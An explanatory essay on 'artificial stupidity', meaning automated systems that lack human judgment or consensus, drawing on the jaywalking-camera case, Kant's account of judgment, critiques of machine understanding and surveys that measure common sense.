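# Artificial stupidity: automated decisions without common sense, consensus or judgment

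## What does "artificial stupidity" mean, and where does this definition come from?

Authorities in China use street cameras and face recognition to catch jaywalkers. One of these systems reported Dong Mingzhu, the head of a large air-conditioning company, for jaywalking after a camera picked up her portrait in her company's advertisement on a passing bus. Lieber, Mailly and colleagues (2023) retell the case in *Some thoughts about artificial stupidity and artificial dumbness* and remark on how good the face recognition was. The system identified her face correctly but treated the portrait as a pedestrian, while anyone standing at the curb would have seen that it was a picture on a bus.

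Artificial stupidity is a learned system's lack of the consensus or natural judgment that people would bring to the same decision. A learned system, or model, is a program whose developers fit its behavior to data instead of writing it out rule by rule. Consensus means measured agreement among a stated group of people, and judgment means the ability to tell which concept, rule or goal fits the case. The fault matters most in automated decisions, which take effect on a system's output with little or no human thought. For example, a camera's match is harmless while an officer still looks at the photograph, but it becomes an automated decision once the penalty follows automatically.

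### A conference talk and a blog post

This meaning of "artificial stupidity" comes from people who build models for a living and is not established in scholarship. It began with a 2019 talk by Vincent Warmerdam at PyData London, a conference for people who work with data. Warmerdam was an algorithm designer at the company GoDataDriven (PyData, *Vincent Warmerdam*). The abstract of his talk, *How to Constrain Artificial Stupidity*, begins with a fence near a ravine and a speed limit on a car, which take away some freedom but which people regard as common sense. Machine learning models typically lack common sense, he wrote, "and the results can be disastrous".

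Warmerdam criticized a habit in his own field, which was running `model.fit()` blindly. In Python, the programming language most of his audience used, this command fits a model to whatever data the programmer supplies. He suggested starting instead with `person.think()`, which is not a real command. Once in use, a model can have side effects that its designers did not foresee, and he thought these could do more damage than poor scores on the usual measures of accuracy. *Artificial Stupidity* (2019), a summary on Paul van der Laken's blog, includes one of his examples, a model in which more smoking leads to better health. Warmerdam thought he knew enough to reject such a model before looking at its scores. The remedies he proposed all restrict a model's inputs or outputs.

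The word "consensus", which appears in neither his abstract nor that summary, comes from a later post on the company searchHub's blog that openly pays homage to the talk. The post, *Machine Learning and Real-World Consequences*, defines artificial stupidity as "the lack of real-world consensus (or natural intelligence) reflected in machine learning algorithms". The reference to judgment comes from the post's dictionary-style definition of "stupidity" as behavior that shows a lack of good sense or judgment.

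The change of wording matters because a single person can have common sense, while consensus belongs to a group and can be measured by asking its members. The "or" in the parenthesis wrongly equates consensus with natural intelligence. A whole town can agree on something false, and one sensible clerk can notice what everyone else has missed. searchHub gives no argument for the equation in its post, which is a company blog post with no experiment behind it. The definition is best taken as a working label for a problem that practitioners recognize.

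A similar idea appeared before 2019 in *Artificial Stupidity* (Denning and Denning, 2004), a one-page satire in a computing magazine about a United States government run entirely by software. The automated trade commission confuses Hormel's canned meat with junk email and closes the company for purveying spam. The automated justice department misinterprets "filing suits against Microsoft" and ships the company half a million pinstriped jackets and trousers. In both cases, the software recognizes the word but chooses the wrong meaning. This is close to the sense defined above, although the examples are fictional and neither Warmerdam's abstract nor searchHub's post refers to them.

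Academic authors have since used the phrase for other purposes. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, a *Frontiers in Psychology* article with the short title "On 'Artificial Stupidity'", Bishop uses it more as a philosophical term than an engineering one, to discuss whether computation could ever amount to a mind. Closer to this report's subject, Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, examined absurd chatbot answers that circulated online in 2024 and distinguished procedural from contextual stupidity. Miscounting the letters in a word is procedural, and seems to come from how the software splits up text. Advice to glue cheese onto a pizza is contextual, because the system lacks common-sense knowledge about what people may eat. Only the contextual kind is a clear case of artificial stupidity as defined here.

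Sarkar also warns that researchers who use chatbots' wrong answers to joke questions as rhetoric can undermine attention to real failures. Almost nobody who asked a chatbot how many rocks to eat wanted dietary advice. They wanted something to laugh at, and the wrong answer gave them that. The warning applies less to cases like Dong's, where the person affected hadn't asked the machine anything.

### What fitting does, and where it stops

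How a system comes to lack something so obvious is easiest to see in the smallest learned system there is, a straight line. Suppose a firm that sells school uniforms online wants to estimate a customer's height from age, so that parents need not find a tape measure. It has measured four children (the numbers are invented, but ordinary):

| Age in years | Measured height (cm) | Height from the fitted line (cm) |
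|---|---|---|
| 4 | 103 | 103.6 |
| 6 | 116 | 115.2 |
| 8 | 127 | 126.8 |
| 10 | 138 | 138.4 |

The programmer chooses the form of the model, height = *a* + *b* × age, and the computer finds *a* and *b*. To do this, the computer needs an objective, a quantity that the fitting procedure makes as small (or as large) as it can. The usual objective is the sum of the squared errors, with one error for each child. The line with the smallest sum is height = 80.4 + 5.8 × age, and its errors are all under a centimeter. The line is excellent by this objective, because its sum is 1.20, compared with 674 for a rule that gives every child the average height, 121 cm.

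The training conditions are the range and mix of cases the data came from, here children between 4 and 10. An estimate for a child of 7 is an interpolation because it falls inside that range, and the line's answer of 121 cm is sensible. Extrapolation means estimating for a case outside the range. The line gives 80.4 cm for a newborn, about 30 cm too long, and 312.4 cm, over ten feet, for a customer of 40.

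A second rule follows the same line up to the age of 18 and then stays level at 184.8 cm. Its errors on the four children are identical to the first rule's, so its total is also 1.20. Nothing in the data or the objective favors one rule over the other. Any adult would pick the second, because everybody knows that people stop growing. The fitted line lacks that knowledge, and adding more children under 10 to the data would not supply it.

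In Lieber and colleagues' general description, a supervised learning system learns from example pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a problem and *y* is its known solution. They assume a true function *F* such that *y* = *F*(*x*). The system uses the training set *TS* to produce a function *F*<sub>*TS*</sub> that should approximate *F*. Its designers estimate the error by comparing the two functions, which they can do only at points where they have a *y*. Lieber and colleagues observe that learning beyond memorization always carries a risk of being wrong, which the algorithms reduce by relying on the situations available but cannot remove.

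When a model has only one input, it is easy to see where the data end. Real models may have hundreds, and a case can then fall within the range of each input even though the combination is new. For example, a firm that recorded weight as well as age might have data on four-year-olds and on children who weigh 35 kg, but none on four-year-olds who weigh 35 kg.

A bad estimate does harm only when it is acted on. An employee who reads "312.4 cm" on an order form notices the error and phones the customer, but if the number goes straight to the cutting machine, a 40-year-old teacher who wanted a tracksuit receives trousers that are far too big. The formula returns an estimate for any age, and searchHub attributes much of the problem to developers building models that always return a result.

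Warmerdam said that algorithms "merely automate, approximate, and interpolate", and that extrapolation is the dangerous part. This is a good warning to managers, but it is too narrow as an account of artificial stupidity, since a model can go wrong well inside its training conditions. searchHub's own leading example, a widely used Boston housing dataset with a column on the number of black residents, involves no extrapolation.

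### Stupidity by design

In an older use, "artificial stupidity" refers to deliberate errors. This use goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation. An interrogator might expose the machine by giving it arithmetic problems. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes Turing's reply that the machine would make mistakes on purpose.

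In video games, artificial stupidity means making computer-controlled characters play worse on purpose. A computer-controlled gunman can have perfect aim, but a player who dies on entering a room has no fun. Lars Lidén's essay "Artificial Stupidity: The Art of Intentional Mistakes" explains how to hold such characters back. *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, a set of university lecture slides by Laird and Jamin, lists eleven of his rules. Enemies should miss with their first shot so that the player has a second to react. They should have horrible aim; *Half-Life* scattered its characters' bullets across as much as 40 degrees. When a dozen enemies surround the player, only a couple should attack at a time, "kung-fu" style, while the rest reload or look busy.

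The same list separates planned weaknesses, which make a character more believable, from unintended mistakes, which remind players that they are fighting a program. *What is Game AI?* (Dill, 2013), a chapter for game developers, uses "artificial stupidity" for the unintended mistakes, in which a character chooses an action that "looks obviously wrong or just doesn't make any sense", such as walking into a wall or ignoring a player who is shooting. Game developers thus use the phrase both for a deliberate technique and for the fault they most want to avoid. Dill's definition came six years before Warmerdam's talk and is close to the one given there, except that Dill judges an action by how it looks to the player. He would even remove some things that real people do, such as often changing their minds, which makes a game character look broken.

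Google Duplex, a system for carrying out tasks by telephone, announced in Leviathan and Matias's *Google Duplex* (2018), is a more doubtful example of deliberate artificial stupidity. In a sample call transcribed in Quartz's *Google is trying to get computers to talk as awkwardly as humans* (2018), the synthetic voice asked a hairdresser for a time "between 10am and, uh, 12pm". Trazzi and Yampolskiy count the "uh" as artificial stupidity because a caller can book a haircut without it. Google told the Daily Herald that people were more likely to hang up when the hesitations were missing, and that more calls succeeded with them. If so, the hesitations made the system better at its job, so "stupidity" is an odd word for them.

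Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to limit artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level ability across the board, for the sake of safety. They proposed to keep it from far surpassing people by capping its hardware and perhaps by copying some human biases into it. They put the storage capacity of the human brain at no more than 10<sup>15</sup> bits, yet considered anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe for the machine, because with about that much it could store all of English Wikipedia. They conceded that a machine with slow hardware might still think better than any human, so hardware caps would not be enough. Their plan would withhold an ability on purpose, whereas nobody deliberately kept the Chinese camera from knowing that buses carry advertisements.

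### Persistence, and the need for a standard

Lieber and his co-authors use the term differently, in response to one of their group, the French comedian François Rollin. He had written that artificial stupidity should be easy to build, since any system that gives wrong answers will do. His imaginary machine answers "8" when asked how many stars there are in the universe. The four computer scientists in the group objected that this is merely nonsense. In their view, a stupid answer comes from a process that could have been intelligent but went wrong. They also distinguish two French words for "stupid". *Stupide* usually describes someone who draws a wrong conclusion when the right one is easy, and *bête* describes someone who draws no conclusion at all.

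They add that one stupid answer does not make an agent stupid, since every human being gives some, and that stupidity means persisting in an error despite good enough reasons to drop it. Machines are at a disadvantage by this test because many have little contact with their surroundings, and all of them can repeat a mistake very fast and without tiring. The uniform firm's line would give 312.4 cm for every customer aged 40, however many parcels came back, until somebody refitted it. Such persistence makes artificial stupidity more harmful, but the definition taken from searchHub does not require it, because a system can lack judgment in a decision that it makes only once.

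Lieber and colleagues argue that nobody can call an answer stupid without a standard to compare it with, and this applies to every sense of the word. Sometimes the standard is universal, as with the product of 12,345 and 67,890, which is 838,102,050. Even then, some wrong answers seem more stupid than others. An answer of −1 looks stupid to anyone who knows a little arithmetic. 838,102,051 is off by only 1, yet some people will find it stupid because a multiple of 67,890 has to end in 0. 838,012,050, which has two digits swapped, is off by 90,000 but probably seems more forgivable. Lieber and colleagues speak of a "distance" from the expected result. Their own example suggests that people judge a mistake by how easily its maker could have noticed it, rather than by numerical distance.

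For other questions, no universal standard exists. Some people think it stupid to serve Scotch whisky with ice, and others think it normal. Lieber and colleagues include reasonable decision-making in general among these questions, since it has no single agreed model. This is a problem for a definition about decisions, so where logic and arithmetic do not settle what the right decision was, the definition relies on "consensus", the agreement of some group of people. It then has to specify which group. Any group would reject trousers for a customer ten feet tall, but whether a drinks machine that put ice in every whisky was stupid would depend on the bar.

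## What is judgment, and can rules or data supply it?

A bar can make a house rule against ice in whisky. If a customer then orders a whisky sour, which bartenders shake with ice, deciding whether the rule covers it takes judgment. The classic account of this ability comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant called the understanding the faculty of rules, and judgment the faculty of "subsuming under rules", or telling whether a case falls under a given rule. In earlier work he had given this task to the "healthy understanding", a phrase close to the everyday German for common sense.

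### Kant's regress

Kant argued that no set of rules can supply judgment (the passage is A132–134/B171–174 in the standard numbering). His argument runs as follows:

1. A rule covers some cases and not others, so anyone who uses it has to tell whether it covers the case at hand.
2. Suppose that people can tell this only by consulting a further rule about when the original rule applies.
3. The further rule also covers some cases and not others, so its user has to tell whether it covers this one.
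4. If telling always takes a rule, the user now needs yet another, and so on without end.
5. But people do apply rules, and nobody consults an endless series of them first.
6. So at some point people apply a rule without consulting another one.

The owner of the bar might add that the ban covers only whisky served on its own, but the next customer might order whisky with a splash of water. However many clauses the owner adds to the rule, the bartender still has to recognize which of them applies to the order.

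Kant concluded that judgment is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician, a judge or a ruler may know excellent rules well enough to teach them and still stumble in applying them. In a footnote, he wrote that a lack of judgment "is just what is ordinarily called stupidity" and has no remedy.

The six steps of the regress show that instructions alone cannot supply judgment, but they do not show that a lack of judgment has no remedy. They leave open whether people are born with judgment or acquire it in some other way. Kant allowed that a physician might make mistakes for lack of "examples and actual practice". He called examples the "go-cart" of judgment, after the wheeled frame in which toddlers learned to walk. He also thought that examples could do harm, because they seldom fit their rules exactly, and people who rely on examples get used to treating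 rules as formulas instead of principles.

The regress also leaves open whether judging follows some procedure. Kant held that a "schema" connects a concept to the things it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment* describes schemata as supplementary rules for interpreting general concepts in terms of shapes and images. The concept "dog", for example, involves a rule by which the imagination can sketch a four-footed animal in general, without picturing any particular one. Kant doubted that anyone would discover how this works. If he was right about schemata, people follow rules that they never consult and could not state, and the regress stops at those rules. The argument does not show that only a human mind can contain such a procedure.

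### Rules written by hand and rules fitted to data

A conventional computer program is a list of written rules, yet the regress does not stop it from running. The processor needs no second rule to apply "if the age is over 18, give 184.8 cm", because its circuits just compare two numbers. The problem arises earlier, when somebody's situation has to be turned into an input. Suppose a 40-year-old mother orders from the uniform firm and types her own age in the box meant for her son's. The improved height rule is sound, but it does not fit this case. It returns 184.8 cm, a plausible height for an adult, and the firm sends a tall man's trousers to a six-year-old boy. A programmer can add a check for mothers, and another for teachers who order for a whole class, but each check covers only a confusion the programmer has thought of.

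The computer scientist Douglas Lenat made the most ambitious attempt to write such knowledge down with his Cyc project, which began in the 1980s and compiled a database of common-sense facts. Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, uses it as evidence against the whole approach. The database reached 25 million entries after 40 years, according to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of the book. Denning thinks even this did not give expert systems, programs that reason from written knowledge, enough background to become real experts. One project's failure does not prove that a larger one would fail, but it fits Kant's argument, because each new entry is another that a program can misapply.

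The regress has less force against a system that learns from examples. People use their own judgment to label pictures of koalas and huskies, and developers fit a model to the labels. Nobody writes a rule for telling the animals apart, so the system can apply a concept without a further written rule. Kant's remark about examples and practice could almost describe this training.

Musso (2023), in *A.S. – Artificial Stupidity*, criticizes statistical AI on this last point. He argues that it gets its grasp of meaning from the people who supply its data, and that it can progress without them only where a finite set of rules captures the whole task, as in chess. That may be true, but people also start by taking their understanding from others. A medical student's first diagnoses are her teachers', and we still expect her to develop judgment of her own.

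A more serious difficulty is that the finished model is itself a rule. The uniform firm's line came from examples, but nothing in it indicates whether it suits a particular customer. The firm could train another model to pick out unsuitable orders, and this would probably catch many of them. But that model would also come from a finite set of orders, and it could fail on a kind of order that was not among them. Kant's regress therefore returns in a weaker form. Each layer of checking can be expected to miss some cases where the rule is misapplied, and only testing can show how many. This does not prove that data cannot supply judgment, because human judgment also comes from limited experience and also fails in some cases.

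### GoogLeNet and its thousand categories

Michael Falk, who teaches eighteenth-century literature at the University of Kent, applied Kant's account to learned systems in an essay also called *Artificial Stupidity*. He separates stupidity of understanding, which is lacking the concepts needed to make sense of a situation, from stupidity of judgment, which is having the concepts but misapplying them. Study can cure the lack of concepts, but it can make misapplication worse by giving a person more concepts to misapply. Falk's example is Facebook's face-recognition software detecting a "face" that is really a picture on a T-shirt, which is almost exactly what happened to Dong Mingzhu. The division into two kinds is Falk's own reading. In Kant's footnote, at least in Norman Kemp Smith's translation, "stupidity" means only a lack of judgment, and a person short of concepts is "obtuse or narrowminded".

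Falk connects this with design writer Don Norman's distinction between slips and mistakes. Someone who slips has the right goal but fails to carry it out, and usually notices soon afterwards, while someone who makes a mistake has chosen the wrong goal. A cook who reaches for the sugar and picks up the salt has slipped, but one who makes a perfect peanut sauce for a guest with a nut allergy has made a mistake. Norman thought experts' mistakes were particularly dangerous because experts "usually give intelligent diagnoses, even when they are wrong", and a clever explanation can keep people believing a wrong diagnosis.

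Falk equates slips with failures of understanding and mistakes with failures of judgment, which is too simple. The cook who picks up salt instead of sugar makes a slip, but she knows what sugar is. A doctor who has never heard of a disease may treat the patient for something else, and that mistake comes from a missing concept rather than poor judgment. Norman's distinction between slips and mistakes is still useful for learned systems because it explains how a system can do a task extremely well when the case called for a different one.

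Falk's main example is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest. It passes a picture through layers of filters. The early ones respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones combine these into features such as an eye or a dog's nose. Falk counted 5,000 filters and 1,000 categories in the network, or about 6,000 concepts, so he did not think it lacked understanding. He reports that it correctly identified 93.33% of 150,000 new pictures. A note adds that this is "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Falk calls the difference between this and accuracy on the best guess unimportant, but it would matter to anyone subject to an automated decision, because such decisions usually rely on the best guess alone.

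The network's last step explains why it always produces a label. For each picture it computes 1,000 scores, *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>1000</sub>, and turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*<sub>*k*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*k*</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>2</sub>) + … + exp(*z*<sub>1000</sub>))

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and no category means "none of these". A chest X-ray therefore receives a label from the same list as a snapshot of a koala. Falk concludes that GoogLeNet makes few slips but is prone to bizarre mistakes, because it has no means of telling whether a picture is the right kind of picture. In an earlier draft of *Artificial Stupidity* he put the point more sharply: the trouble was less the system's narrowness than the lack of anything in it that registered how narrow it was. (He also cites rotated and doctored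 pictures that fool such networks, though these are evidence of brittleness as much as of poor judgment.)

GoogLeNet's designers tried to stop it from applying its categories too rigidly. In each round of training they switched off a random 40% of the filters so that the network would not depend too heavily on a few. This technique, called dropout, helps the network classify new pictures from the same thousand categories. Falk argued that no amount of dropout, clever design or training data could teach the system when to use its concepts.

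This was a fair description of GoogLeNet, but that system is now outdated, and engineers have since dropped the fixed list. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, compares a picture with captions the user writes, although it still picks the best match when none of them fits. Chatbots that accept pictures answer in sentences, so they can say that a face is printed on a T-shirt or that a photograph is too blurred to make out. Falk's "no amount" was too strong, because wider training material and a freer form of answer have given systems a way to treat a picture as unsuitable. Current tests are needed to establish how dependably language models do this.

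Falk also gives a literary example, which shows a side of judgment that image labels do not. In Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*, Artegall, the knight of justice, has an iron servant called Talus who thrashes lawbreakers. Artegall has learned to soften the law with equity and conscience, while Talus applies one formula to everyone, and the lady knight Britomart has to restrain him when he is about to level a city. Talus is often right about who broke the law, but he has no sense of when to relax a rule that does apply, which a bartender or a benefits officer also needs.

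### The claim that machines cannot judge

Falk finds a lack of judgment in particular systems, while Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, finds it in all the AI built so far. He summarizes his case in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. Early AI reasoned in many logical steps from a few facts, while today's learned systems make shallow inferences from enormous numbers of weakly related facts. Smith credits the learned systems with keeping details that the older programs threw away, but he classes both as "reckoning" because both manipulate representations that somebody presents to them. Judgment, in his sense, requires a system to be oriented toward the world itself and to treat reality as the authority over its representations. The system must also have something at stake and care about getting things right.

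Smith's best example is a coffee cup that appears to leap two inches into the air. He would not believe what he saw, and would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, or that an earthquake was under way. Because impossible things do not happen, he would assume that he had made an error and try to correct it. He also mentions a child who lets a catastrophe happen and protests, "But I did everything you said!" The child's excuse illustrates Kant's regress, since no list of instructions could have covered everything that mattered.

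By this standard, GoogLeNet never identified a koala. It mapped an arrangement of pixels to a label number, say 72, which a person took to mean "koala". *Artificial Stupidity* includes this objection, and Falk gives two brief replies. The first appeals to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who saw knowledge as a habit of the imagination. If human knowledge is a habit formed by repeated experience, Smith's distinction between human judgment and machine reckoning has no place in the theory. This shows that we need not accept Smith's view, but not that it is false, and Falk acknowledges that he lacks the space to do the objection justice. His second, more useful reply is that Smith's argument concerns whether a computer could have humanlike intelligence, and a computer can behave stupidly whatever the answer. Readers who object to saying that GoogLeNet "knows" things may add quotation marks,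 but these don't change the effects of an automated decision, such as a fine for jaywalking.

Bishop (2021) makes a broader claim than Smith, that no computation can understand anything. He argues against the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who attributes deep learning's failings to its being mere curve fitting. Pearl wants machines to progress from association (customers who buy toothpaste also buy floss) to intervention (will my headache go if I take an aspirin?) and then to counterfactuals (was it the aspirin that cured me, or the coffee?). Bishop accepts that causal models will help with particular tasks, but they are still computations, and he gives three arguments that computation is never enough for understanding.

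John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that following formal rules does not amount to understanding. In it, a man who reads no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that tells him how to match Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Bishop adds that the man could respond suitably to a joke in Chinese but would never find it funny. Critics reply that the man is only part of a system and that the whole system understands.

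Bishop's second argument comes from the mathematician Roger Penrose, who built on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any sound set of procedures for showing that computations never halt, there is a computation that never halts but that the procedures cannot show never halts. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that it never halts, so mathematical insight must exceed any such set of procedures. Bishop notes that critics have attacked this reasoning since it appeared, and that logicians disagree about where the fallacy lies.

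The third argument, which Bishop devised and named "Dancing with Pixies", is about consciousness. Over a fixed period, with known inputs, a computer passes through a single sequence of states. Anyone can pair those states with the readings of a digital counter, or with the changing states of a rock. If running the program were enough to produce conscious experience, the rock would have it too. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program is not enough to produce consciousness.

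Of the three arguments, only the Chinese room bears closely on automated decisions. Penrose's argument concerns mathematical insight, which an employee does not use when querying an order for ten-foot trousers. The rock argument concerns sensation, and it works only because the inputs are fixed beforehand. Judgment shows in what someone would do if the case were different, and a counter that steps through past decisions cannot respond to a new case.

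Bishop also cites an iPhone user who asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to add "a liter of books" to a shopping list. He took the reply as proof that Siri had no grasp of what books and liquids are. He predicted that chatbots would always be prone to egregious behavior, and that transferring knowledge from one field to another would stay out of reach. The prediction about transfer looks weaker now. The designers of XiaoIce, the Microsoft chatbot he discusses, wrote most of its task-specific skills by hand, whereas a single language model today can translate a letter, explain a contract and write a program. Bishop could answer that such a model has only absorbed examples from every field, and his article does not specify what would count as genuine transfer.

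### Tacit knowledge

Denning reaches a similar conclusion by considering tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. A great violinist, for example, may be unable to tell a pupil how to play beautifully. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists the five areas of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning misses: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. A computer can process only what somebody has encoded in a form it can recognize, and Denning thinks tacit knowledge resists encoding. He calls this "the representation problem".

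This argument is strong against Cyc, because its staff had to put every entry into words, but it is weaker against systems that learn from data. No one can say exactly how they recognize a friend's face, yet software can learn to recognize faces from labeled photographs, as the camera that caught Dong's portrait shows. Denning even grants that neural networks form their own tacit knowledge, which people cannot read. So machines can have knowledge that nobody has put into words, and the dispute is over how much human tacit knowledge leaves traces in text, pictures and recordings. Some of it surely does, since people complain in writing when a shop sends the wrong trousers. How it feels to play the violin may leave very little trace, but few automated decisions depend on that.

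Denning also predicts that large language models will never achieve the objective of the Turing test, which he describes as machine thought indistinguishable from human thought. But he rejects the idea that a conversation test could confirm intelligence, so a model that fooled every interrogator would give him no reason to change his mind.

### What could settle the dispute

One functional reply to Smith, Bishop and Denning is that what matters is whether a system's decisions match those of people with good judgment, not how it reaches them. Bishop concedes part of this when he writes that engineers do not always need "deep understanding" to build a device for a given task. The decision itself is what helps or harms someone who applies for a loan or crosses a street.

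The two height rules show a weakness in the functional reply. A system can agree with sensible people on every case in a test and disagree with them on the next one. The sceptics argue that, in practice, there will always be such cases for a system without understanding. The functional reply therefore holds only if the system also agrees with sensible people on cases unlike those in its training data, including ones that its developers did not foresee.

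Smith's coffee cup example suggests a test for judgment. Testers could give a system readings that cannot be right, such as a pedestrian whose face is a meter high and moves at the speed of the traffic, and record whether the system treats the reading as doubtful, finds a more likely explanation and corrects itself. The readings would have to be impossible in ways the developers had not prepared for. The test would also need events that are strange but real, such as a man crossing the road on stilts, so that a system could not pass by treating every reading as doubtful. People would take the same test, since they miss things too. If people passed but learned systems kept failing however much data the developers added, that would support the view that reckoning cannot produce judgment. If the systems did as well as people on one unforeseen kind of case after another, Smith would have to give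 up the claim that they cannot check their representations against the world.

He could still say that they did not care about the result, and the evidence could not settle whether he was right. Searle stipulates that the man in the room gives perfect answers, so no machine's answers could count against his argument. Bishop's "as-if" understanding would look the same from outside as real understanding. Observing a machine's good decisions therefore cannot settle whether it really judges. The two sides can be tested against each other only on whether the machine's decisions will stay good in unfamiliar cases. Even then, the testers need to know which decisions are good. They can use physics for the coffee cup, but for the whisky sour they would have to ask people.

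## What is consensus, and when does it deserve to be encoded?

Suppose the uniform firm surveys a thousand adults about the order for a customer 312 cm tall. It could ask whether anybody is that tall, whether an employee should phone the customer before cutting the cloth, or whether it is fair to charge more for large sizes because they take more fabric. Each survey would measure consensus, but agreement would have a different value in each case, a difference that searchHub's definition of artificial stupidity leaves out.

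A person's height is a matter of fact that a tape measure can settle, so agreement is only evidence of the answer, and a unanimous crowd can be wrong. Whether to phone is a question of what is sensible, which depends on goals and costs as well as facts. Most people would phone about an expensive pair of trousers, but a firm that sold paper hats for a penny might sensibly send the hat without phoning. Whether the higher price is fair is a question of what is right. No instrument measures fairness, and if most customers are small, a majority could vote for a price that large customers think unjust.

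Sometimes people's agreement on a rule helps make it correct, rather than just providing evidence that it is. Drivers in Britain ought to keep left mainly because other drivers do, and if everyone switched, keeping right would become correct. The developers of a self-driving car should encode a convention like this exactly as people practice it. They have less reason to defer to a majority about fairness, and no reason to let a vote overrule a measurement.

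### Concepts of common sense

Scholars have used "common sense" for all of these kinds of agreement and for several other things. *AI with Common Sense* (Bauer, 2024) distinguishes eight concepts and traces them to three historical sources. The oldest is Aristotle's idea of a capacity that joins the five senses. Someone who hears a faint miaow, sees a four-legged shape and feels soft fur perceives one cat. In the same way, a person at the curb who sees Dong Mingzhu's face, hears the engine and sees the bus around the picture perceives a bus carrying her picture.

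The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid used "common sense" to mean the beliefs that people have to take for granted in everyday life without being able to give reasons for them. Bauer places most AI research, including the Cyc database, under this meaning. He also notices a paradox in listing such beliefs. Once somebody writes a belief down, others can ask whether it belongs on the list, so it is no longer taken for granted.

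The Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico thought that common sense holds a community together. People everywhere have to deal with authority, birth and death, but their institutions handle these differently, and each community's members judge by its customs without reflecting. Vico's common sense includes agreement about what is right, and much of it belongs to a particular place and time, whereas Reid's consists largely of agreement about how things are and is supposed to be the same everywhere.

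Bauer takes another concept of common sense from the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who placed it halfway between intuition and formal calculation. A formal model needs data and a well-defined problem, and choosing between several available models is not itself a formal calculation. The uniform firm had to choose in this way between two height rules that fitted its data equally well. Of these concepts, Hammond's is the closest to agreement on what is sensible to do.

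Politicians often appeal to common sense without measuring whether people agree. Bauer's example is a rhetorical question from a British parliamentary debate on tax avoidance: is it not common sense that Google should pay tax in the country? Such a question treats people as already agreeing, although it is meant to persuade them. He also observes that people tend to invoke common sense when they feel they have already lost something important.

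In computer science, John McCarthy proposed in 1958 that a program has common sense if it automatically draws a wide enough range of immediate conclusions from what it is told and what it already knows. A program could meet this definition while starting from beliefs that nobody shares, because the definition doesn't require other people to share the program's beliefs. Bauer mainly worries that engineers will define common sense as whatever their systems can do, and then find human beings deficient by that standard. Surveys call for the same caution, because a score that measures common sense by agreement may leave out much of it.

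People need some agreement before they can disagree, however they define common sense. In section 242 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that communication by language requires agreement in judgments as well as in definitions. He illustrated this with measurement. Two tailors might define the centimeter the same way, but if they regularly got different lengths for the same trouser leg, they couldn't use the word to place orders with each other.

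Developers can't avoid encoding this sort of agreement. Labeling pictures "pedestrian" is useful only because the labelers would mostly apply the word to the same things. In Wittgenstein's preceding section, an imagined critic asks whether human agreement decides what is true, and he answers that people agree in the language they use, which is different from agreeing in their opinions. The people of a town can therefore share the word "witch" and still be wrong about every woman they call one.

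### How much do people agree on?

Common sense is often defined as "what all sensible people know". *How "Common" is Common Sense?*, from CSSLab, a social science laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that this is circular, because we recognize sensible people by their common sense. Two CSSLab researchers, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, avoided this circularity in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They asked 2,046 people about 4,407 statements and made no assumption about who was sensible (figures from their abstract, reprinted in Lewis's *Who Knows*, 2024).

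*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026), a later article by the same researchers and a colleague, uses the same data, describes them more fully, and also puts the questions to language models. The researchers recruited the raters, English-speaking residents of the United States with an average age of 44, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The statements came from news articles, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two databases built for AI research, and people whom the researchers asked directly. Each rater saw 50 randomly chosen statements, and each statement had about 23 raters. Raters said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

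The researchers combined the two answers into a score, which they call commonsensicality:

1. Let *s* be the share of raters who agree with a statement. Its consensus is *c* = 2 × |*s* − 0.5|, which is 0 when opinion splits evenly and 1 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees.
2. Its awareness, *a*, is the share of raters who correctly predict which side the majority takes.
3. Its commonsensicality is *m* = √(*c* × *a*), the geometric mean, which is high only when *c* and *a* are both high.

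For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of the 22 expected most people to agree. That gives *c* = 0.73, *a* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.83. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Its consensus, *c*, is 0.14, so its *m* could not exceed 0.38 even if every rater had predicted the majority correctly.

Awareness is a useful addition because people rely on common sense when they deal with strangers. A driver has to know that red means stop and expect other drivers to know it too. But the score measures only how widely people share a belief, so a myth that everybody believed, and knew everybody else believed, would score a perfect 1.

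Plainly worded statements of fact about the physical world scored highest. Nguyen and colleagues put the average gap between facts and opinions at 9.38 points out of 100. *Common Sense* (2024), a press report copied onto a travel blog, lists "triangles have three sides" near the top and "all human beings are created equal" among the statements that fewer people considered common sense. Statements about technology and science scored high, while those about philosophy scored low. According to CSSLab, people overestimated how many others would agree with statements about religion but were almost exactly right on average about technical ones. A developer who guesses at the level of agreement on religion instead of measuring it is therefore likely to overestimate it.

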